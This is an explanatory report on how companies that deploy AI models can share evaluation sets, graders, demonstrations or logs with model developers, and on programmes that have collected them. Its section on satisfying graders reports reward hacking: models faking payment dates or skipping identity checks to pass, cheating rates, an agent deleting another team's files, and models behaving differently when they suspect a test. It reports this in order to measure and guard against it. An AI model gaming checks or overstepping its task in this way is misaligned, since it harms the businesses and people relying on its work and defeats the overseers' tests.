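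A scoring formula that works for measurement may need changing before a developer uses it as a reward. Suppose the refund assistant gives four answers to the $64 headphones claim. A perfect answer scores 1.00, a curt one that fails every question about tone scores 0.85, one without the identity check scores 0.75, and a polite one that never issues the refund scores 0.40. A common algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) compares each score with the group's average, which here is 0.75. The model becomes more likely to give the perfect and curt answers and less likely to give the one with no refund. The answer without the identity check scores the same as the average, so this comparison does not discourage it.

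The retailer could reward only answers that reach its pass mark of 0.80. Training would then discourage the assistant from skipping the identity check, but a curt answer would get the same reward as a courteous one. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* recommends a score that changes gradually rather than a pass-or-fail verdict, because it gives the model more to learn from. The retailer could follow that advice and still set the score to zero whenever the assistant skips the identity check.

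The algorithm learns from differences between answers, so it learns nothing from a prompt whose answers all score 0 or all score 1. For this reason, OpenAI tells customers not to use the method for tasks the model never gets right. It also asks for tasks on which qualified experts agree and a lucky guess scores low. OpenAI warns that if one label dominates the data, the model may learn to guess it, and suggests balancing the data or giving rare cases more weight. The retailer's set follows real traffic, so a training file would need a larger share of claims above $100 than the set has.

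OpenAI suggests starting with several dozen to a few hundred examples and allows up to 50,000. The platform saves the three checkpoints with the highest average reward on the second file, so that file is validation data, although OpenAI calls it a test set. A customer that wants an independent result needs a third group of items. The service covers only one older model, o4-mini, and changes only the customer's own copy. A developer could run the same loop on its general model, using its own prompts and graders from many deployers.

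### Rubrics as rewards

A program can check whether a refund reached the right card but cannot judge medical advice. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether rubrics could supply the reward where a program cannot judge the answer. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer. The model being trained, the small Qwen2.5-7B, then gave 16 answers to each prompt, and GPT-4o-mini judged them.

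The researchers turned these judgements into rewards in two ways. In the explicit version, the judge decided whether the answer met each criterion *j* (*c*ⱼ = 1) or not (*c*ⱼ = 0), and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met:

*r* = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ

One version gave an essential criterion a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7, an optional one 0.3, and avoiding a known pitfall 0.9. An answer that met an essential and an optional criterion but missed an important one would score 1.3 out of a possible 2.0, or 0.65. In the implicit version, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a single rating from 1 to 10. This did better overall, but it gives a deployer less control over priorities.

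The experiment closest to a deployer's situation used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics written by physicians. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 of the conversations and tested on 1,000 others.

| What guided the training | Score on the 1,000 held-out conversations |
|---|---|
| Expert answers for the model to imitate | 20.4% |
| Judge's rating with no rubric | 23.9% |
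| Judge's rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubrics, without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubrics | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubrics, using reference answers | 35.9% |

Training on one group of rubrics clearly improved answers to conversations outside that group. The physicians' rubrics and those a model wrote using reference answers did about equally well. Rubrics the model wrote without reference answers did barely better than the method that used a reference answer and no rubric. Rubrics apparently need expert knowledge, but a deployer may be able to supply it as good answers and let a model turn them into criteria. In the main experiments, a fixed list of general criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

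GPT-4o-mini was the judge both in training and in the main tests, so the models may partly have learned to give answers that this judge scores highly. However, models trained with science rubrics also improved by up to 7% in relative terms on a multiple-choice science test, where scores depend little on a judge's preferences. A later paper, *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026), extends the method to agents. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that a mix of automatic checks for closed questions and rubrics for open ones did better than either alone. The retailer's set has a similar mix.

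When a developer uses a deployer's graders as rewards in training, the model learns the deployer's judgement in fine detail, and nobody at the developer has to interpret it first. The model also learns the graders' mistakes. Items held out of training can still show how the model handles new requests, but the same graders will miss any fault they rewarded. A retailer that has shared its graders for training should have its managers read a sample of answers, or write a new grader for the final test.

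### Training on the items themselves

Anthropic advises test writers to prepare a reference solution for each task, to prove the task is solvable. A developer could train the model to imitate those solutions, or use the items as prompts for reinforcement learning. The model can then learn everything in the set, including the correct decision on each of the 400 requests. The retailer can expect the model to handle those requests well, and perhaps similar ones, but can no longer use the set as a test, because the model may have memorized the answers.

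A model can train on test questions without memorising their answers. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained models on one half of a mathematics test, rewarding answers that matched the model's own most common answer without revealing the correct one. The models scored only slightly lower on the other half than on the half used for training. A developer that trains on questions together with their answers may not get the same result.

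Even so, a deployer with plenty of new traffic might choose this option. The retailer could release last year's items for training and draw 400 new ones from this year's conversations.

### Training on the test task

Writing new examples for a missing skill is a form of training on the test task, a term from *Training on the Test Task* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024). The developer uses knowledge of what a test will ask but doesn't train on the questions themselves, much as a student practises essay questions before an essay exam. The researchers consider this acceptable, or at least unavoidable, unlike training on the test's own items.

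Researchers studied 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Among models with equal training compute, those trained after November 2023 beat the older ones by about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then trained every model further on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests and 600,000 mathematics problems, and the newer models' advantage almost disappeared. When they gave only some of the older models this extra training, a similar gap appeared between those models and the rest.

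Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also took two tests on which the newer models had no apparent advantage and rewrote them as multiple-choice questions. The newer models then did better than the older ones. They had evidently improved at multiple choice, which memorised questions could not easily explain. These models are now old, but developers still prepare for known kinds of test.

Such preparation is often why a deployer shares a set. If the developer adds tasks about returns to its training because the retailer's assistant handled returns badly, and the assistant improves, the higher score is not misleading unless someone takes it as evidence of something broader. A hotel chain, for example, might see the retailer's result and assume that the model will handle cancellations equally well. Preparation can also improve the assistant's performance on the test more than its performance with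 real customers. The language model that plays the shopper may always give its order number when asked, and an assistant that has practised with it may not know what to do when a real shopper can't find the number.

Comparisons between developers are harder to interpret. Suppose the retailer sends half of its set to one developer and nothing to a rival, then tests both models on the other half. The result is a fair guide to which model would run the refund desk better today, but weak evidence of which developer would do better with the same information. Wang and Heckel found that models fine-tuned for mathematics scored an average of 27 points higher than the models they came from, but the gap almost disappeared once all of them had practised on the test. One group, which had been trained on a stronger model's answers, kept its lead. On a test of clinical decisions, models scored far lower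 before practice than after it. A retailer with an unusual test format could therefore reject a good model that had not practised on that format.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same practice before comparing them, but note that this is difficult when one developer has trained on proprietary data. Here the retailer owns the data, so it could send the same practice items to every developer it is considering.

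### Satisfying the grader without doing the job

A grader checks for signs of good work, and a model may find ways to produce those signs without doing good work. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. The invented refund set allows this in at least two ways. Its tone rubric gives credit for stating a payment date, so a made-up date would count. Its tool-call grader checks only that the assistant ran an identity check before paying, so an assistant could learn that the shopper's details do not match, pay anyway, and still pass.

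Measured rates of this behaviour vary widely between models. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. Gray Swan's definition of cheating covers more than tampering with scores. In one scenario, an agent asked to free space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was using. The rates suggest that the same weak grader is much riskier with some models than with others, though they do not predict how often a refund assistant would cheat.

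The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reached a compatible conclusion from its cybersecurity tests. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat at least sometimes. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) gives the rates as 12.6% of runs for GPT-5.6 Sol and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. Cheating did not consistently rise or fall with capability, so AISI thinks training methods have a large influence on it. When asked afterwards, the models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking them was an unreliable check.

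What agents know about the test also matters. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% cheated in the first round. A model trained with the retailer's graders as its only reward is in a similar position. The harm may also spread beyond refunds. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports an August 2026 study by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat in training went on to misbehave more seriously. A developer therefore has good reason to audit a customer's graders before training a general model with them.

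Some precautions take little effort. OpenAI's platform reports the average reward from each grader separately, so a customer can notice when a model is improving on only one of them. A retailer can keep one grader out of training and use it only for testing. It can also use Efroni's method of planting a known loophole in a task and counting how often models use it. For the refund desk, the loophole could be a valid-looking claim from a shopper who fails the identity check.

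A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested, as Anthropic acknowledges about its own audits. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) argues that suspicion prompted by the tasks themselves is less of a problem if the same tasks occur in real use, because the model would be equally suspicious there. Using items from real conversations helps, but the model could still recognise a test from details such as an order database with only three customers.

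### When deployers want different things

A developer with a general model may receive many evaluation sets. Suppose 50 deployers each send one, and a candidate model scores 1 point higher than the current one on 49 of the sets but 15 points lower on the retailer's. The average rises by 0.68 points, so a developer that decides by the average will release the candidate. If it weights the sets by revenue and the retailer is a small customer, the loss will count for even less.

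The developer could instead promise to hold back any model that does significantly worse on any deployer's set. But if each of the 50 sets has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a candidate that is no worse for any deployer would still be held back about 92% of the time (1 − 0.95⁵⁰). A workable rule would probably hold back a model only for failures that any deployer would consider serious, such as paying a refund to the wrong person.

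Failures that appear in many sets are the best candidates for new training. If 30 of the 50 sets show agents acting before they have checked who is asking, one batch of new examples could help all 30 deployers, as well as others that never wrote a set. A failure that affects only the retailer will be a low priority, even if it does the retailer serious harm. Deployers with unusual needs may therefore get the least help, even though they have the most to tell a developer.

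Some deployers want incompatible behaviour. One retailer wants claims up to $100 paid at once, while another wants a member of staff to approve every refund. If the developer trained the model on both retailers' evaluation sets with neither policy in the prompt, the model would be rewarded for opposite actions on the same request and could learn only to compromise or guess. Each policy belongs in that company's system prompt, and the general model needs to be good at following whichever policy is there.

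The developer can test that by running a valid claim for $120 with three different prompts. The model should pass the claim on if the prompt sets the limit at $100, pay it if the limit is $150, and pass it on if the prompt requires staff approval for every refund. A model that has learned the first retailer's limit from training will fail when the limit is $150. A deployer that wants its set used this way should include the policy text with every item, exactly as its assistant receives it, so that both retailers' scores can rise together.

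Prompts cannot settle every conflict. The developer's own rules still take priority, and many deployers never specify ordinary qualities such as length, warmth or readiness to ask questions. If one deployer's set rewards short answers and another's rewards full explanations, but neither prompt mentions length, the developer has to choose a default that will disappoint one of them. That deployer can usually fix this by adding a sentence to its prompt, if it notices the change in its own tests.

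## Evaluation sets compared with training data and written instructions

If a deployer can fix a fault by adding a sentence to its prompt, it may not need to send the developer anything. It could also send worked examples, or the raw record of its customers' conversations. For example, the retailer could respond in four ways to the refund assistant's mistake of counting the 30-day return period from the day of the order instead of the day of delivery:

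- It could write "The return period starts on the day of delivery" in its system prompt, or in a specification for the developer's staff.
- It could collect demonstrations, meaning conversations in which its own staff applied the rule correctly, for a model to imitate.
- It could hand over last month's usage logs, including the conversations in which the assistant wrongly refused a claim.
- It could write evaluation items, such as a claim made 33 days after the order but 28 days after delivery, with a grader that requires payment.

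| | Evaluation set | Demonstrations | Usage logs | Prompt or specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it conveys about intent | Which outcomes pass, and how much each failure matters | One acceptable way to handle each request | What customers asked and what the model did, usually with no verdict | The rule, as far as the deployer has put it into words |
| Examples needed (rough) | Tens to hundreds | Dozens to many thousands | Thousands | None, or a few |
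| What the developer can learn about the business | Its rules, priorities and known weak points | How its staff work, with real cases | Its customers' words and its whole traffic | Its rules |
| How the deployer can check the result | Run items the developer has not seen | Write separate graders | Watch later complaints and ratings | Write test items |
| Who benefits | Every customer, if the developer acts on it | Usually one customer, through its own copy | Every customer, if the developer trains on them | One customer, immediately |

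### The case for evaluation sets

A demonstration contains a method as well as a result. A staff member might open the order, read the policy, ask the shopper for the delivery date and then pay the refund. A model that learns to imitate these steps may ask for the date even when the order record already contains it. If a grader checks only for the correct refund, the model can skip the question. Being able to choose a different method becomes more useful as models improve, because a new model may find a shorter one than any the staff use.

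OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* supports this. It recommends describing what a good result looks like, which constraints matter and what evidence is available, then letting the model choose how to get there. It also warns customers against carrying over every instruction from an older prompt. Unlike a requirement that $64 must reach the original card, instructions about method can become a handicap when the model changes.

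Models change often, but a deployer can reuse the same evaluation set. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement for GPT-5, which shuts down on 11 December. By November, OpenAI was recommending GPT-6.1 Sol instead. A retailer planning the move could run the same 400 items on the old and new models. OpenAI similarly advises customers to run representative requests on both models and compare the results before switching. The retailer could also reuse a file of demonstrations, but would have to pay for the training again. Evaluation sets can still become outdated, for example when new models pass every item.

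An evaluation set also lets the deployer check whether the developer understood what the deployer wants. If the developer's staff misread a written specification, the mistake may go unnoticed until shoppers complain. If the retailer sends the developer 200 items and holds back another 200, a model built on a serious misreading will probably score low on the held-back items.

Deployers need this kind of check whichever channel they use. OpenAI's *Model optimization*, a guide for API customers, tells them to write evals first, then a prompt, and to fine-tune only if the task calls for it. *Is Fine-Tuning Still Valuable?*, an essay on the website hamel.dev, argues that nobody can fine-tune effectively without an eval system. This is a good reason for every deployer to write an evaluation set, but a weaker reason to think the set is the best thing to send to the developer, since the retailer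 could keep all its items for checking and send demonstrations for training.

### The case for training data

A grader judges an answer but does not supply a better one. Suppose the retailer wants refunds split correctly between a gift card and a bank card, and the model manages this in 1% of attempts. It will need 100 attempts on average to produce its first correct answer, and a pass-or-fail grader gives every failure before that the same score. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the average information in one verdict is

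*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits.

A pass/fail grade provides on average about 0.08 bits of information per attempt when the model succeeds 1% of the time, and at most one bit, when it succeeds half the time. Partial credit provides more, but a single demonstration shows the model every step of a correct answer.

Demonstrations can also cover far more situations than an evaluation set. If the retailer's staff handle 40,000 requests a month and one in 1,000 involves a special rule for goods sold as a bundle, the full month contains about 40 such cases. A random sample of 400 requests has only a 33% chance of including even one (1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰). But nobody will have reviewed all 40,000 conversations, and if the staff got 3% of them wrong, 1,200 would teach the model to break the policy. An evaluation set of 400 items is small enough for a few people to check one by one.

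Fine-tuning on demonstrations changes the weights without anyone at the developer having to interpret a test or decide that the retailer's problem deserves attention. OpenAI lists four gains over prompting alone:

- The customer can supply more examples than would fit into one request.
- Its prompts can be shorter, which makes each request cheaper and often faster.
- It can train on sensitive material once, so that it need not include examples of that material in every request.
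- It can train a small, cheap model to do one task well.

The second of these mattered to Indeed, a job-listing company that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to write recommendations for jobseekers. The Decoder's *OpenAI expands fine-tuning offering and believes in custom AI models for businesses* reports that Indeed cut the tokens in its prompts (the word fragments developers charge for) by 80% and went from one million recommendations a month to about 20 million. If each recommendation took one request, the total prompt text still quadrupled (20 × 0.2), but without the cut it would have grown twentyfold. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now an old model, and a current one might not need such long instructions.

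Some training data can also convey preferences that are hard to put into a rubric. OpenAI recommends training on single correct answers for tasks such as classification or producing a fixed format, and on pairs of a better and a worse answer for tone and style. A reply could satisfy all three yes-or-no questions in the retailer's tone rubric and still sound cold. A manager may still be able to pick the warmer of two replies without being able to say exactly why, and a few hundred such choices might convey more to a model than the rubric does.

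Couch (2026) explains in *You probably don't want to fine-tune* that fine-tuning can damage a model's general abilities, especially when it can change every weight. In Couch's example, a model that sorts insurance claims depends on many abilities that its builder would not think to train. Similarly, a refund assistant tuned on thousands of routine conversations might get worse at reading an angry message in Portuguese. The retailer would notice before its shoppers did only if its evaluation set included such a message.

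### Graders and demonstrations at equal numbers of examples

The health experiment by Gunjal and colleagues allows a rough comparison between rubrics and expert answers. With the same 3,500 training conversations, a model rewarded according to physicians' rubrics scored 14.4 percentage points higher than one trained to imitate expert answers.

Rubrics may not account for most of the 14.4-point gain, since rewards from a judge with a reference answer but no rubric produced 11.3 of those points. Much of the gain seems to come from grading the model's own answers against a standard instead of giving it answers to copy. A deployer that already has good answers from its experts could offer them to a developer as reference answers for a grader, without breaking them into criteria first.

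Training on graded answers gave the model more to learn from than imitation did, with the same number of conversations. The model wrote 16 answers to each prompt, so one pass through 3,500 prompts produced 56,000 graded answers, compared with 3,500 answers to imitate. This suits a deployer whose experts are busy, because computers do the extra work, but the developer has to pay for the computing.

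The test also favoured the graders, because it scored answers with the same kind of rubrics that had guided the training. A test based on patients' health, or on which answers doctors would send, might have shown a smaller gap. Because the researchers held all the data themselves, the study provides only indirect evidence about handovers between companies, in which a developer might misread an item or not open the file.

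### When a prompt is enough

For the return-period fault, the retailer should try changing the prompt first. A sentence added to the prompt takes effect at once, without negotiating a contract or waiting for the next model. It applies only to the retailer's own assistant and is easy to reverse. OpenAI tells customers that prompting "may be all you need", and *When to fine-tune and when not to*, a letter published by DeepLearning.AI, estimates that many teams then using fine-tuning could probably have got good results from prompts, a few examples or simple agent workflows.

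The argument has grown stronger as models have become better at following instructions. According to OpenAI's guide *GPT-5.5*, the model interprets prompts literally and thoroughly, so specific instructions work well when a product needs them. The guide advises customers to define success criteria and stopping rules. A retailer that does this puts in its prompt much of what it would otherwise put in its graders. The assistant can then apply the retailer's standard in every conversation, and the developer's researchers never need to see it.

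Prompts still have limits, because a new model may handle unstated requirements differently, as Yang and colleagues found. OpenAI describes GPT-5.5 as more concise and direct by default and warns that customer-facing products may need explicit instructions about warmth. A retailer whose old model was warm without being asked could restore the warmth by adding a sentence to the prompt, but only after a test or complaint had revealed the change.

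A prompt also can't supply an ability that the model lacks. If the assistant misreads photographs of handwritten receipts, telling it to read them carefully is unlikely to help much. To decide which items to send, the retailer should first write the best prompt it can and run the whole set with it. The developer doesn't need to work on items that now pass, because they had failed only for lack of instructions. Items that still fail are evidence of a weakness in the model, which may affect other deployers too. A set of 60 such items, each with the full prompt attached, would probably be more useful to a developer than 400 items, most of which fail only because nobody told the model the rule.

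### OpenAI's withdrawal from fine-tuning

OpenAI once expected customers to rely heavily on training data. In April 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* predicted that the "vast majority of organizations" would develop customised models. When it opened GPT-4o to customers' training data later that year, OpenAI's *GPT-4o fine-tuning* promised strong results from a small number of examples. Two years later the company began closing the service in steps:

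- On 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost the ability to start.
- On 2 July, so did organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days.
- On 23 October, OpenAI was due to shut down o4-mini, the only model it listed for training with graders, together with its fine-tuned versions.
- On 6 January 2027, the remaining customers will no longer be able to start new training jobs.
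- On 14 January 2027, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o will shut down, and their fine-tuned versions with them.

OpenAI says that fine-tuned models will remain available until it retires their base models. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on the last permitted day will therefore be able to use the result for about eight days, unless they can arrange dedicated capacity. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a customer with a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini asked whether the money spent on it would be wasted. Another participant expected six months' notice before the model disappeared, but on 14 October OpenAI gave three months' notice.

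The retirement schedule gives dates but no reasons. *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026) quotes the email in which OpenAI explained the decision to customers. In the email, OpenAI says that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones, that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", and that it sees fewer uses that require fine-tuning. OpenAI has detailed figures on how its customers use both prompts and fine-tuning. But it also saves the cost of maintaining the service, and customers who depend on fine-tuning might weigh the reasons differently. Sawers was writing for Tessl, which sells evaluation systems and other tools for coding agents, so the publisher also had an interest in the subject.

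Sawers reported in May that Google still offered fine-tuning for Gemini and Amazon for Claude, and that companies could still train open-weight models themselves. Laurie Voss of Arize, which sells monitoring tools for AI, gave a more complicated account than the one in OpenAI's email. Voss said that a few firms with their own machine-learning teams, such as the coding companies Cursor and Cognition, are training models more than ever, using reinforcement learning on their own products, while most others now improve the prompts, tools and evals around an unchanged model.

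A retailer that uses OpenAI's models has no choice but to be in the second group. If its best prompt fails, it can no longer fix the problem by training a model through the self-serve platform. It can change supplier, train an open-weight model, or persuade OpenAI to improve the general model. The closure gives deployers more reason to send evaluation sets, though it doesn't oblige OpenAI to act on them.

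OpenAI is also closing its evaluation tools. It announced in June that customers' existing evals would become read-only on 31 October and that the Evals dashboard and API would shut down on 30 November. It directs customers to Promptfoo, another testing tool. A retailer that keeps its items in ordinary files and its graders as ordinary programs can move them easily, but one that built its graders inside OpenAI's platform has to rebuild them elsewhere. An evaluation set is therefore not automatically more durable than a fine-tuned model.

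### Anthropic's Development Partner Program

Anthropic has a programme for the usage-log channel. Anthropic's *About the Development Partner Program* invites companies to share their Claude Code sessions so that Anthropic can improve its services and train models on them. The main terms are these:

- The programme covers what the company's programmers send to Claude Code and what they receive back. It excludes Anthropic's chat applications and API calls unrelated to Claude Code.
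- The sessions must go through Anthropic's own API. Customers who reach Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services cannot take part.
- An administrator joins on behalf of the whole organisation, and all its members are in the programme from then on. Anthropic tells them about it.
- Anthropic may store the data for up to two years, compared with a standard 30 days for commercial customers. A company can leave at any time, but Anthropic may keep what it has already received for the rest of that period.
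- Companies with a zero-retention agreement, under which Anthropic does not store their data, are not eligible.

The contract is broader than this description. Under Anthropic's service terms, a customer that turns on the setting lets Anthropic use "the data that Customer submits to the Services" for its products, including for training models, and the clause does not mention Claude Code. A cautious company would ask Anthropic to confirm the narrower scope in writing.

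Anthropic at first paid for the data with a discount. In mid-2025 it offered members 30% off, which cut the price of text the model read from a cache by $0.09 per million tokens. According to Anthropic's help pages, the discount ran until 31 July 2025 and ended early if the organisation left the programme. Anthropic now describes the programme without mentioning a discount, as one for companies that want to help shape Claude, and says that shared sessions improve Claude's coding for all users. Those users include a participating company's competitors, who benefit without exposing any of their own code.

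Programming is a favourable case for learning from logs. A session may show that the tests failed, the programmer asked for a different approach and the tests then passed, which nearly establishes which approach was right. Refund conversations rarely contain similar evidence. The shopper may thank the assistant for a refund that the policy forbids, and nothing in the log would mark it as a mistake. The retailer could not send those conversations through the programme anyway, because they do not come from Claude Code.

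A company that wants to report one bad session without joining can use Claude Code's feedback command. Anthropic keeps these transcripts for five years and may use the feedback to improve its products. Claude Code also asks some users to rate a session, then asks separately whether Anthropic may look at the transcript. Anthropic keeps transcripts shared through this second route for up to six months and does not train on them. A feedback report with an explanation is close to an evaluation item, because it contains a real input and somebody's judgement of the result. The programmer would still need to add a test that fails on the bad output and passes on a good one.

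## Programmes through which companies have shared evaluations

Since 2023, OpenAI has asked outsiders for evaluation sets through a public collection on GitHub, a data-sharing setting for API customers, and a programme for selected startups. Other deployers have kept their tests private and given developers only the results. It is fairly easy to find out what these arrangements collected, but much harder to find out whether they changed any released model.

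### OpenAI Evals

OpenAI launched Evals in March 2023, the same month as GPT-4. It combined free software for testing language models with a public registry to which anyone could submit tests. Contributors who followed a template didn't need to program. They supplied a file of test data and a short settings file, and could have a model grade the answers.

According to the introduction to OpenAI's *Evals*, contributors released their data and grading logic under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, alter or sell the material if they keep the copyright notice. OpenAI also reserved the right to use the data in "future service improvements". Few deployers would put their business rules on the open web under those terms. The retailer could have submitted a made-up item about counting a return period from the day of delivery, but not its fraud checks. Other developers could also have trained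 on whatever the retailer submitted.

For a limited time, OpenAI rewarded each accepted eval by giving the email address linked to it early access to GPT-4, which then had a waiting list. On OpenAI's forum, fehzan (2023), a paying customer who had joined the list on 14 March, asked eleven days later for a faster way to get access, and another user pointed to the offer. The reward was good for an individual programmer but of little use to a bank that could negotiate its own access, and it stopped being useful to anyone once GPT-4 was on general sale.

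OpenAI told contributors that its staff "actively review these evals when considering improvements to upcoming models", but it did not name an eval that had led to an improvement.

### Free runs for shared evaluations

In October 2024, OpenAI offered API customers a private version of the same exchange. According to the original offer, as quoted by users in the forum thread *OpenAI Evaluation is not free*, customers who shared their evals could run up to seven a week for free until the end of the year, and OpenAI would use the evals to "improve and evaluate our future models". A customer started the thread after being charged for a first run despite having turned on sharing, and nobody in it found out why. In September 2026, OpenAI still listed seven free runs a week on its help page and said that shared data would "inform future evaluation and training of models".

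Of the three OpenAI programmes, this one comes closest to a deployer handing over its own set. The items stay off the public web, and OpenAI has permission to train on them. But OpenAI's request to leave out confidential and proprietary material applies here too, and customers may share only data they have permission to share. For the invented refund set, these conditions would affect each kind of material differently:

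- The 30-day return period is on the retailer's website, so items that test it are safe to share.
- The requests came from real shoppers. The retailer has removed their personal details, but it would still need to check that its privacy notice allows this use.
- The $100 limit is internal, because a shopper who knew it could split a large claim into small ones. It appears in the policy text that accompanies every item.
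- The signs of fraud that staff look for are secret, and an item that tests for them gives them away.

The retailer could replace $100 with an invented limit and lose very little, since the developer should be teaching the model to follow whatever limit the prompt contains. But it would have to drop the items about fraud checks, because the developer would learn nothing about the real signs of fraud from made-up ones.

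OpenAI also excludes accounts with zero data retention. Hospitals and banks are among the most likely to want that arrangement, so the programme probably misses many of the deployers whose rules are hardest for outsiders to guess.

The free runs were worth little compared with the work of preparing a set. Seven runs a week of a 400-item set, with three attempts at each item, come to 8,400 attempts. If each attempt uses 5,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, the week's runs would cost about $118 at the prices in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.1 in the API*, which are $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens. That saving might persuade a startup to share a set it already had, but it would be unlikely to persuade a large retailer to pay a lawyer to review one.

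### The Pioneers Program

On 9 April 2025, OpenAI announced a programme that offered companies a more substantial reward, the time of its own researchers. The researchers would work with several companies in each industry, including law, finance, insurance, healthcare and accounting, to design evals for that industry. OpenAI wanted these evals to "guide model development" and promised to publish them "at a later date". It would also help each company use reinforcement fine-tuning to produce custom models for its three most important uses. The first group would be a handful of startups.

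Writing an evaluation set together avoids some of the problems of handing over a finished one. OpenAI's researchers could ask why an answer was wrong, as Anthropic's can when a colleague on the Claude Code team writes an item. But the promise to publish gave startups a reason to withhold their hardest cases, which they would not want competitors to read. The likely result was a test of what law firms in general need, without the peculiarities of each firm.

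Twenty months later, OpenAI does not appear to have published any evaluation set under the programme's name. It may have kept the sets private or folded the work into other tests. OpenAI is also winding down its self-serve fine-tuning service, which weakens the fine-tuning half of the offer.

### The end of the Evals platform

The evals that customers shared ran on a dashboard that OpenAI planned to close on 30 November 2026. By 18 November, OpenAI was listing the dashboard and its API as read-only, which was the first stage of the closure. OpenAI does not seem to have confirmed the final shutdown or postponed it.

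It is also unclear whether evaluation sharing will continue. The September help page still described it three months after OpenAI announced the dashboard's closure, but did not mention a replacement. Promptfoo, the replacement OpenAI recommends, is an open-source tool that customers can run on their own computers. OpenAI announced in March that it was buying the company behind Promptfoo to build the technology into its platform for business agents.

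A retailer that runs its set through Promptfoo still sends the inputs to OpenAI's API, and OpenAI has a separate setting for sharing ordinary inputs and outputs. If the retailer turned that on, OpenAI would receive the requests and the model's replies, but without the graders these would be little more than a usage log. The database checks run on the retailer's computers, so OpenAI would not receive them. It would receive the tone rubric only if the retailer used an OpenAI model as the judge, because the rubric would then be part of a prompt.

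### Private tests of unreleased models

Some deployers share the results of a test with developers but not the test itself. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, was doing this by October 2025. Its president, Russell Kaplan, said in The Information's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI Are Using Cognition's Coding Test* that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had asked Cognition to run unreleased models on a private benchmark called Junior Dev. The benchmark contains problems that a junior programmer might meet, mostly changes to existing code. Cognition sent back scores and comments on specific weaknesses, such as trouble with very long inputs.

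Such a comment is more useful to a developer than a score, and it reveals no evaluation items. But the developer cannot check the transcripts, so it has to trust Cognition's diagnosis.

Anthropic has a similar arrangement with a small group of customers, and its *Behind the model launch* (2026) describes how they tested Claude Opus 4.6 on their own work before its release. Bolt.new ran its automated evals and tried the model by hand, and by the end of the first day its staff had filled a shared document with test apps and observations. Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, reported a score of 90.2% on its BigLaw Bench, with perfect marks on 40% of the tasks. These customers got the model only days before everyone else. That was enough time to find a serious fault and perhaps delay the launch, but it left little time for new training, so most of what Anthropic learned could only have helped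 a later model.

OpenAI published results from several deployers' private tests when it released GPT‑4.1 in April 2025:

- Thomson Reuters, testing the model in its legal assistant CoCounsel, improved its accuracy in reviewing multiple documents by 17% over GPT‑4o.
- Blue J, a tax research company, found GPT‑4.1 53% more accurate than GPT‑4o on its hardest tax cases.
- Carlyle, an investment firm, measured 50% better retrieval from very large documents full of financial data.
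- Windsurf, which makes a code editor, reported a score 60% higher on its coding benchmark.

OpenAI did not give the underlying scores. If the figures are relative, "53% more accurate" could mean a rise from 30% to 46% or from 60% to 92%. OpenAI also chose which results to publish. If a new model were no better than the old one, and 20 partners each measured the change with a standard error of 5 points, the best of the 20 results would still show a gain of about 9 points on average. The GPT‑4.1 results are probably not all luck, since the model also improved on public tests, but they likely overstate the improvement.

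Many deployers test models only for their own benefit. The health company Fullscript built a benchmark from its own code and used it to compare models and the software around them. Its *Benchmarking the agents that write our code* explains that public tests could not show how an agent would handle the company's conventions or safety constraints. Databricks and Cursor have built similar tests. The developer of a model that does badly on such a test may notice that it has lost a customer, but it won't learn why.

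### FrontierCode

In June 2026, Cognition announced a test that it intended model developers to compete on. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 programming tasks from 36 open-source projects. The projects' maintainers wrote the tasks and decided what they would require before accepting a change. Each task took more than 40 hours to create, so the whole set took over 6,000 hours.

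The graders separate "blockers", faults that would make a maintainer reject the change, from lesser matters of quality. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other solution earns the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Some of the checks are unusual:

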